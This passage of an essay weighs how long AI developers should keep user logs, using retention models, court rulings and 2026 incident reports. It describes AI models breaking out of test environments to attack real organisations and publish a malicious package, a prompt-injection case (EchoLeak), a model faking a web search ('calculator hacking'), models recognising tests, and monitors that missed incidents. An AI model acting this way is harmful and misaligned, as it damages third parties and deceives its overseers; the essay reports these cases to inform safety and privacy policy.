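The benefit is 4 after three months and 2 after six, so the developer should delete the log at six months. Before then, each month adds more than it costs, and afterwards it adds less. More generally, if B is the starting benefit, C is the monthly cost and H is the time the benefit takes to halve:

retention period = H × log₂(B/C)

Keeping the log for six months gives a net benefit of about 14, compared with about 11 for three months and 8.5 for a year. Keeping it for 18 months gives −2, which is worse than never storing it.

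The retention period depends most on how quickly the benefit fades. If the benefit took six months to halve instead of three, the period would double to a year. Doubling the starting benefit to 16 would add only three months, and doubling the monthly cost to 4 would subtract three. If the starting benefit were below 2, the developer should not store the log.

How long a developer keeps a log also depends on whose costs it counts. Suppose the monthly cost of 2 is 0.5 for storage plus 1.5 for the expected loss from disclosure. A firm that received the whole benefit but bore only a tenth of the loss from disclosure would face a monthly cost of 0.65 and keep the log for almost 11 months, although six would be best overall. Van Heerde, Fokkinga and Anciaux (2009) similarly argued in *A framework to balance privacy and data usability using data degradation* that service providers ignored privacy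 risk and kept data as long as possible. They proposed choosing the period that best serves the provider and the user together.

The rule of no longer keeping a log when the benefit first falls to the cost assumes that the benefit keeps falling. But some harms are discovered years later, and a log that seems useless after six months might then become important. In the example, keeping the log from month 6 to month 24 would cost 36 and yield about 8.5 in ordinary benefits, so it would be worthwhile only if the expected value of a late discovery were above 27.5. A developer that expects late discoveries therefore has to compare all the remaining benefits with all the remaining costs.

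The rule also assumes that the harm and expense of keeping a log stay the same. If storage were free and the harm from disclosure faded as quickly as the benefit, the benefit would always be four times the harm, and the developer would never have a reason to delete. This may be roughly true of a log that contains only an expired password. But a log about someone's illness could become useless for investigating incidents long before it stopped being sensitive.

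New information can change how long a developer should keep a particular log. If a classifier flags a conversation or an investigation begins, the expected benefit of keeping that log rises. This gives the developer a reason to keep it longer, but not to keep millions of unrelated logs longer.

Companies set retention periods without knowing every future use of the data. King and colleagues compare indefinite chat retention to Google's former policy of indefinitely storing searches linked to an account. In 2020, Google changed the default to 18 months.

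### Could a rare catastrophe outweigh the other costs?

A defender of long retention could object that these examples greatly understate the safety benefit. AI systems might help someone carry out a terrorist attack, or cause a disaster through their own actions. Suppose an archive has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would cause a loss of 10 million. The expected benefit is then 100, and subtracting the expected loss to users of 2 hardly changes the total.

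This objection has some force. If the worst outcomes are severe enough, they can account for most of the expected benefit of keeping logs, and a developer that examined only ordinary incidents would underestimate that benefit. The absence of past disasters would be weak evidence against it, because disasters are rare.

But the relevant probability is the chance that the archive prevents a disaster, which is much lower than the chance that a disaster occurs. A disaster has to be coming, it has to be preventable, the logs have to contain a warning that someone finds in time, and no other source can have given the same warning. If each of these four conditions has a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000 and the expected benefit is 1,000. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the expected benefit is 0.1. The first set of guesses makes the logs extremely valuable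 and the second makes their safety benefit negligible, and few people could say which is closer to the truth.

Keeping logs could also lead to catastrophe. A single breach could disclose the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and a repressive government that obtained an archive could use it to find its critics. Anyone who counts the chance of preventing a remote disaster in favor of keeping logs has to count these risks against it.

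Even a very large benefit does not necessarily justify keeping logs forever. In the retention example, making the starting benefit a thousand times larger extends the justified period from six months to about three years, because the benefit still halves every three months. Justifying permanent storage would require evidence that old logs remain useful for preventing catastrophes.

### Can the public benefit override a right to privacy?

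In the example with a safety benefit, keeping the logs gains the public 4 and the firm 1.3, while users lose 1.8 on average. The total is positive, but adding these figures assumes that other people's gains can cancel the users' loss. Someone who regards privacy as a right can reject that assumption and hold that a developer may not impose a risk on users for the sake of the public without the users' agreement. Increasing the public benefit from 4 to 8 would not answer this objection.

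The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, took a version of this position on national laws that made telecommunications companies keep traffic and location data, which show whom people contacted, when and from where. Although such data can help the police solve crimes, the court ruled that keeping everyone's data to combat serious crime "exceeds the limits of what is strictly necessary". It objected to the retention itself, whether or not anyone had misused the data.

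The court allowed general retention of data when there is a genuine and serious threat to national security, according to SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* (2020). Retention may last only as long as strictly necessary, though a government can extend it if the threat continues. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (2025) describes the result as a hierarchy of objectives, in which national security can justify general retention but public security can justify only targeted retention.

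These rulings concern laws that compel companies to store data, and an AI developer that chooses to store chats is in a different legal position. But they do show that a rights-based approach can consider benefits without adding them up. Under such an approach, a purpose must be serious enough to justify the intrusion, and small gains to many people don't make it so. Preventing a mass-casualty attack might qualify, but "developing new services" would not. The developer would still have to show that it needed everyone's logs, not just those of people it had reason to suspect.

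Defenders of retention have two further replies. The first is that people injured by AI systems also have rights, and deleting the evidence may leave them unable to prove what happened. The second is that users can waive their right to privacy by agreeing to storage. This second reply depends on informed consent, and van Heerde and colleagues doubted that users of free services knew how much privacy they were giving up.

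People who agree that privacy is a right may still disagree about when a developer infringes it. If storing a conversation without permission is already an infringement, better security does not change that, and the developer needs consent or a sufficiently serious purpose. If only disclosure is an infringement, then storing a log imposes a risk, as driving a car does, and most people accept that we may impose small risks on others for good reasons. On this view, the size of the risk matters even to someone who rejects weighing gains against losses.

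## What have stored logs revealed after the fact?

How much risk to users is acceptable depends partly on how useful their logs turn out to be. Anthropic and OpenAI provided some evidence of this in 2026, when they published several accounts of going back to old records after something had gone wrong.

### What investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe what an investigator would want to see. Agents are AI systems that act on their own to carry out tasks, for example by browsing the web or running code. Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation accident investigation and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. These causes include system factors, which come from how the developer built the agent, contextual factors, which come from its task and surroundings, and "cognitive errors", which are flaws in how the agent observed,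 understood, decided or acted. The term "cognitive errors" does not imply that agents think as people do.

Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains hidden malicious instructions and then sends its user's private information to a stranger. The system factor might be that the developer's software failed to filter out the instructions, and the contextual factor would be the page itself. The cognitive error might be that the agent treated text on a web page as an order from its user. To find out which of these mattered, investigators need three kinds of information:

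- Activity logs record everything that goes into and out of the agent's components. They include the user's prompts, the developer's standing instructions, the pages the agent read, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and timestamps and identifiers.
- System documentation covers how the developer trained and built the agent and what changed in each version. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the model, so that they can rerun the incident.
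- Tool information describes the browser, payment service or other software that the agent used, what the agent did with it, and what state the tool was in before and afterwards.

An ordinary conversation log holds only part of this, and even a complete activity log can leave gaps. For instance, the log of an agent working in a web browser may not show whether the user accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session.

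According to Ezell and colleagues, users' prompts help to identify only contextual factors, while the model's reasoning and actions can help to identify all three kinds of cause. The text that is most sensitive for the user is therefore not always the most informative for an investigator. But it is hard to keep the model's reasoning and actions without the user's text, because the reasoning often repeats what the user wrote, and nobody can rerun an incident without the complete inputs.

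They advise developers to store complete logs by default for an initial period, with anonymised user identifiers, and to extend the period if an investigation requires it. They would also let developers keep logs for longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent can make purchases, even if nobody has reported an incident. They don't say how long the initial period should be, but they cite Anthropic's 30 days as an example. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention.

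This is a proposal, and Ezell and colleagues' case study mainly shows what investigators lack. It concerns EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could list likely causes from public information, but without Microsoft's logs they could not establish why Copilot had complied.

### Anthropic's search of its test transcripts

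The best-documented search of old records is Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests, which followed an accident at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began searching its test transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet when it should not have. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents.

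The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake in the test environment, which Anthropic used through an outside partner called Irregular, had left the connection open. In six runs Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. In four of these it attacked the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

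The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before the search. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, it might never have learned of the April incident, and the victim might not have either.

The first search was incomplete. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an "agentic search", a search carried out by an AI agent. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that was to investigate the incidents, Anthropic noticed a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. One of these runs, recorded about seven months earlier in January, contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

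Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training runs and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

This result is only partly reassuring. Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the first stage had passed over, so both stages could have missed an incident without obvious signs of internet access. Finding the four known incidents again is a fairly weak test. A scan with an 80% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 41% of the time, so Anthropic's scan could still miss one incident in five. A scan with a 50% chance would catch all four only about 6% of the time, so Anthropic's scan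 is unlikely to be very poor. These figures may make the scan look better than it is, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan.

Anthropic also used the stored transcripts to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, since Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. By September it had read the models' reasoning more closely and rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether they would act differently. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Ezell and colleagues recommend this sort of reconstruction, which requires both the full transcript and the model. If Anthropic had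 kept only a short summary written in July, the first explanation would have been hard to correct.

Anthropic also used the transcripts to test its newer monitoring systems. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a system that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed one of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on.

Long retention was necessary here only because nobody had looked sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticized this in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, writing that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). He also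 asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments. Such logs would have been a second source of evidence and could in principle have revealed the outside connections without anyone reading a transcript.

OpenAI was slow too. Casar cites its admission that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but nobody escalated the matter. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI later rated as "critical" two further incidents that it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened.

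### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

AI developers pay contractors to converse with their models and judge the replies, and they use these judgements in training. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its main safeguards, a set of classifiers that block help with making biological weapons, had not been working on the platforms where contractors do this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on any contractor traffic until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access in that time, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

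The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the recording of suspicious conversations as well as the blocking, so Anthropic had no list of flagged exchanges. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, to examine everything people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

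Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

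A search that finds nothing can still justify keeping the records. Before this search, Anthropic knew only that tens of thousands of people, vetted by outside vendors, had used its models for eleven months without the filters. If staff had found a serious attempt to make a weapon, they could have warned the authorities. Because they found none, the company could reasonably treat the gap as a fault to repair rather than an emergency.

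The evidence is less reassuring for the red-teaming transcripts. If 35 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. Red-teamers also have a good excuse for asking dangerous questions, so a malicious contractor could hide more easily among them than elsewhere. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

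This episode suggests that logs may not lose usefulness steadily as they age. Claude Sonnet 5 did not exist when the earliest of these conversations took place, and a developer with better tools may learn more from an old log than it could have at the time. It is unclear how much the newer model added, because the classifiers that should have been running all along might have picked out many of the same transcripts.

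Anthropic also concluded that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In another problem on the same platforms, a few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip rather than from its records.

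### Misuse through customers' accounts

Anthropic has also used customers' traffic to investigate crime and espionage. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how often old logs help.

Several of the operations were too spread out to understand from a single request. One Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations and saved its target lists and stolen passwords between sessions so that it could resume where it had stopped. Anthropic linked another operation to Russian state espionage and identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including government ministries and makers of military drone components. Knowing the targets makes it possible to warn them. Anthropic contacted victims as well as the authorities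 about suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it.

The campaigns were short compared with the retention periods in dispute. One attacker targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen API key for around three weeks, and a politically motivated French-speaking hacker ran a campaign for a month. A developer that stored everything for 30 days and noticed such activity while it was happening would have most of the record, and could then keep the relevant logs for longer, as Anthropic does with flagged conversations.

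Stolen API keys make it harder to store only suspects' logs. A key identifies the customer who pays for the traffic, so a thief's requests appear under the victim's account in the developer's records. The hacktivist used only stolen keys and rotated between them, so the campaign's traffic blended in with that of the rightful owners. The evidence was therefore in innocent customers' accounts, and Anthropic's investigators presumably had to look at some of those customers' own traffic to separate it from the hacktivist's.

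These cases support keeping some customer logs for a while. Most of the cases involved AI agents carrying out or coordinating attacks, and logs of that work are very different from someone's questions about an illness or a divorce. Research on ordinary use depends much more on personal conversations like these.

### Records that OpenAI failed to write

Most published accounts of old logs come from companies that had the logs. Cases in which investigators looked for a record and found nothing are harder to find, but OpenAI has described a failure that could produce such cases.

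The audit logs for OpenAI's API record administrative actions in a customer's account, such as creating a key or adding a user, and contain no conversations. In November 2025 OpenAI split a large internal service into several smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish audit events. From then on, the events that this service handled disappeared. An unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. OpenAI learned of the problem from customers, opened an incident on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix in a little over two hours.

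Recovering the missing months was much harder. OpenAI asked Microsoft's Azure cloud service for detailed records of changes to its databases, but Azure had none available, and OpenAI's own systems had not stored every past change. OpenAI could partly rebuild the log from other data, but for six of the 18 affected event types it could recover only the latest change to each item. It permanently lost the "actor" details, which identify who took each action and from what internet address.

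The loss matters most in cases like those in Anthropic's threat report, where criminals who had broken into an organisation created new keys so they could return later. A customer investigating such a break-in could learn from OpenAI's rebuilt log that someone had created a key in December, but not who. OpenAI warned that the gaps could hamper some investigations and suggested that customers use their own identity records as a second source. A customer with good records of its own might lose little, which is Long's point about substitutes. OpenAI did not report any investigation that had failed because of the gaps, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm they did.

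These records take up little space and reveal much less about people than their conversations do. They may also be more useful for investigating stolen accounts. A developer that wanted to get better at investigating incidents with little loss of privacy could start by keeping these records reliably.

### Would 30 days have been enough?

The table compares the cases. Its last column shows whether investigators could have done the same work if the developer had deleted everything after 30 days, the retention period that Anthropic now requires for its most capable models.

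| Case | Type of record | Age when searched | Had the developer foreseen the use? | Would 30 days have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Anthropic incidents, found in July 2026 | Test transcripts, with no users | Up to about 3 months | Partly; it already reviewed samples | Not for the April incident |
| Fourth Anthropic incident, found in August 2026 | Test transcript, with no user | About 7 months | Partly, as above | No |
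| Missing filters on contractor platforms | Conversations by contractors and staff | At least 11 months for the oldest | No; it did not know the filters were off | No |
| Crime and espionage using Claude | Customers' traffic, some of it on stolen keys | Unclear; campaigns lasted from days to a month or more | Yes | Probably for the shorter campaigns, if someone noticed in time |
| OpenAI's missing audit events | Administrative records, with no conversations | Up to about 3 months | Yes | No; OpenAI never stored the missing details |

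Three of the five cases appear to support keeping records for longer than 30 days. But faster review would have worked as well for Anthropic's test transcripts. If the company had scanned every transcript within a week, it could have found all four incidents then, and the victims would have heard months earlier. Its new live monitors should make such late discoveries rarer.

The contractor case is a stronger argument for long retention because the safeguard itself failed. Many developers would like to keep flagged conversations for a long time and delete the rest soon, which works only if the flagging works. Nothing was flagged on the contractor platforms for eleven months, so under such a policy Anthropic would have deleted almost everything it later needed. If traffic was steady, a 30-day limit would have left it with about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges, all from the last month.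 Faster review would not have helped either, because the system that should have done the reviewing had failed.

The clearest successes, however, came from records of tests and of contractors' work. A transcript of Claude attacking a fictional company doesn't record anyone's private life, so keeping it for years requires little beyond storage and protection for any data taken from real victims. Contractors wrote their conversations as part of a job. The expected loss from disclosure is close to zero for the tests and probably small for the contractors, so even a modest chance of a safety benefit would justify keeping both. None of the cases shows a developer preventing or explaining a serious harm by going back to old, unflagged private chats.

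Such chats could sometimes serve this purpose. If the same setting had switched off the filters in Anthropic's consumer app, the company would have wanted to search its users' conversations in the same way. It could have searched the conversations users had left in their accounts, but not those they had deleted more than 30 days earlier, and someone who had asked for help with a weapon would have had a strong reason to delete the conversation.

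## Does safety research need old user conversations?

Someone investigating an incident usually needs the log of one particular conversation. Researchers studying how people use a model need many conversations, but they can usually substitute one for another. Research may therefore need fewer logs than incident forensics does, and it can often use new ones.

### What tests leave out

Developers test models before release, often with prompts they have written or chosen for their difficulty. These tests can show whether a model will help with a dangerous request. Developers learn little from them about how often people make such requests, or what happens over a hundred messages with someone who is lonely or frightened.

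*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones in which Claude might lead people into false beliefs, or make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

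About 1,100 of the conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Most often, Claude agreed too readily with something the user already believed, such as that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and the user built on each confirmation. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave the potentially harmful ones more approval than average, so a developer that relied on ratings would have missed the problem.

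Anthropic has also studied how people supervise AI agents. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and judged what kind of work it was, how much the user seemed to know about the task, and who had made each decision. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions with apparent novices reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or better. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%.

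A benchmark with no human user could not have produced these results, but logs also have gaps. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone used the code, and Sharma and colleagues could seldom see what people did after the chat.

### Replaying old prompts to a new model

OpenAI uses past conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers cut off a ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the release, the researchers check the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

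OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replayed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations to predict how models would behave after release. The conversations dated from August 2025 to March 2026, and all came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. In 13 cases, the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The paper reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

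Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for genuine conversations, whereas it recognised about 99% or more of the traditional tests.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were only about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model. The replay's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which they expect to be able to fix.

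Replaying conversations through a new model requires the users' exact words, because the model cannot answer a summary as it would answer the person. However, the conversations do not seem to need to be old. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent prompts may give the best predictions. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions complicate that comparison, but it does not support keeping prompts for years.

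OpenAI also has AI models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse and assess whether ChatGPT caused it. This can turn up kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list.

### How Clio works

The two Anthropic studies drew their findings from conversations without showing the researchers the text. The tool behind much of this work is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced and Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in stages:

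1. A model reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions about it, such as what task the user is working on.
2. As it writes each answer, the model follows an instruction to leave out names and other identifying details.
3. Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
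5. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.
6. Researchers see the descriptions and the size of each cluster, but no conversations.

Only the first two stages need the full text. A developer could run them on each day's conversations and then delete the originals. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a complete run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, so 100 million would cost roughly $49,000 at the same rate.

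Clio's developers tested its accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right category. They also ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions.

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they switch off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. In this way they found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio still looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

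### What leaks out and what gets lost

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* by running their own copy of the system on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. They found that an outsider who knew a few facts about someone and could add conversations to the dataset could sometimes learn that person's illness from the published descriptions. With Claude models running the system, this worked for about a quarter of the targeted conversations in a dataset of 1,000, but for 2% in a dataset of 100,000. The model that checks for private information flagged none of the descriptions that revealed an illness.

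Anthropic considers this sort of attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know in advance what the researchers were asking or which weeks they were studying. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know. The risk to any one user in a large study is probably small, but that depends on the attack being hard to carry out, and no guarantee rules it out.

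*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured a cruder kind of leak. Mehta planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations, then had software describe each cluster of conversations by quoting examples. Planted text appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Dropping clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and masking anything that looked like an identifier reduced the leaks to zero. However, the masking software was designed to recognise the planted text, so real identifiers might be harder to catch. The protection also removed 41% of the clusters, and unusual behaviour is most likely to be in small clusters.

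A stronger form of protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system like Clio that meets this standard. Let M be the system, and let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Then for any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

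Here ε controls how much difference one conversation can make, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding someone's conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Urania adds random noise when it forms the clusters, measures their sizes and counts keywords. It then writes each cluster's description from the keywords alone.

This protection reduces detail. Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania covers topics less well than an unprotected system, even at weak privacy settings. The protection also conflicts directly with one purpose of safety research. If no single conversation can noticeably change the results, researchers cannot learn from them that one user came close to building a weapon.

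### Outside researchers and unreadable data

In August 2026 Anthropic published early results from a pilot in which three outside groups ran their own studies through Anthropic Insights. The groups were a Stanford laboratory that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people feel while using it, and METR, which is measuring how much time coding agents save. Each study used about 250,000 conversations or Claude Code sessions from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

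According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the research for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people misuse Claude, but it had no say in the conclusions. It edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the published clusters and could not. They worked only from the finished data, so they did not test what happens when someone plants conversations beforehand.

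Accuracy was a harder problem. Claude will answer almost any question about a conversation, so if researchers ask what went wrong in each one, it will report a problem in all of them. Anthropic's staff reword their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations, and Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question for this reason. Anthropic also warns that cluster descriptions tend to exaggerate harm, and advises against using them to estimate how common harms are.

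These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. A few thousand conversations that users had agreed to let researchers read would help more than a vast archive that researchers may study only through a model.

### Which questions need old text?

A developer can measure trends as conversations arrive. If it counts signs of emotional dependence every week and stores the totals, in ten years it will have a ten-year trend without needing the old conversations. When it adopts a better classifier, it can run the old and new versions side by side on current conversations for a few weeks to see how their counts differ.

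This works only for questions that someone has already asked. But many new questions will be about how people use AI at that time, and researchers can answer those with new conversations. They need old text to compare the present with a past period that nobody measured.

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether the patterns they had found were becoming more common, but their main sample covered only a week. So they used conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate and severe cases had increased, especially after May 2025. They could not say why, because new Claude models came out at about that time and the kinds of people who leave feedback may also have changed. A random sample of ordinary conversations from the same year would have removed the second explanation.

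For the Claude Code study, Anthropic also applied a classification that was new in June 2026 to sessions from as early as the previous October. It found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Anthropic could not have measured that fall with the new classification if it had deleted everything after 30 days.

Developers can make some comparisons with the past without old logs. A developer that has kept an old model can run it on this month's prompts and compare its replies with the current model's. This shows how the models differ, but not how users have changed.

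Research on dependence may require the most intrusive records, because researchers would need to link one person's conversations over a long period. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not see whether the same person relied more on Claude over time. Volunteers who had agreed to this linking would be a better source than everyone's logs.

### Samples, donations and summaries

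Suppose a developer has 100 million chats, of which 10,000 show some worrying pattern, and it keeps a random 1% of the chats. The sample should contain about 100 of the 10,000 cases, and usually between 80 and 120, so the developer would estimate the total at 8,000 to 12,000. It would then know that the problem exists and roughly how large it is. It would also detect a 50% increase from one year to the next, but could easily miss a 20% increase.

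Rare events are another matter. If the developer keeps a share s of its chats, and k of them show the pattern, then:

chance of keeping at least one case = 1 − (1 − s)^k

A 1% random sample has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurred 300 times. The chance is 63% if the failure occurred 100 times, about 10% if it occurred 10 times and 1% if it occurred once. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give an equivalent figure for their own work, in which a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure with a rate of 0.003%.

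The sampling method also affects privacy. If the developer picks 1% of chats at random, someone with 500 chats has a more than 99% chance of having at least one kept. If it picks 1% of users and keeps all their chats, 99% of people have nothing in the archive, and researchers can follow the rest over time. The people it picks are much more exposed, which is a reason to ask for their consent first.

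The table compares the sample with other things a developer could keep.

| What the developer keeps | Pattern with 10,000 cases | Single event | Question first asked next year | Replay to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million chats | All 10,000 | Present, if someone can find it | Yes | Yes |
| A random 1% | About 100 | 1% chance | Yes, for common patterns | Yes |
| Donated chats | Depends on who donates | Almost certainly missing | Yes, for the kinds of use that people donate | Yes, less accurately |
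| A summary of every chat | Countable if the summaries mention it | Perhaps, if its summary mentions it | Only if the summaries happen to cover it | No |

WildChat gives some idea of how well donated chats work. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to the release of their conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat prompts in place of recent ChatGPT ones, the average error in their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The loss is modest for public data that is two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so the data contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that agents now do.

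Volunteers can also tell interviewers things that logs lack, such as what they did after a conversation or whether they regretted it. Anthropic interviews users about AI and may share their de-identified answers with outside researchers, if their choices during the interview allow it.

Summaries take up little space and cover every chat, but they preserve only the details a model selected at the time. They can also remain sensitive. In Annamalai and colleagues' test, about half of the summaries a Claude model wrote of individual medical conversations still revealed the illness, and about a fifth revealed the person's age. A developer that stored a summary of every chat for years would therefore still hold a large collection of private facts.

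A developer could combine these methods by keeping weekly totals for known problems, a small random sample for new questions, and a larger share of the conversations that its classifiers flag. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures: researchers oversample risky conversations, then correct their estimates for the oversampling. The random sample protects against classifier failures. If Anthropic had kept only a random 1% of the contractor conversations from the eleven months when its filters were off, it would still have had about 12 of the 1,197 that it later marked as high risk. It could then have roughly estimated the scale of the problem, but the sample would probably have missed the one conversation that mattered most, had there been one.

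Only the full archive is certain to contain an event that happened in a single chat, and finding it there is difficult. In an archive of 100 million chats, a classifier that wrongly flags one chat in 1,000 would flag about 100,000 along with the right one, and someone would have to read them or trust another model to do so.

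## What harm can come to people whose conversations are kept?

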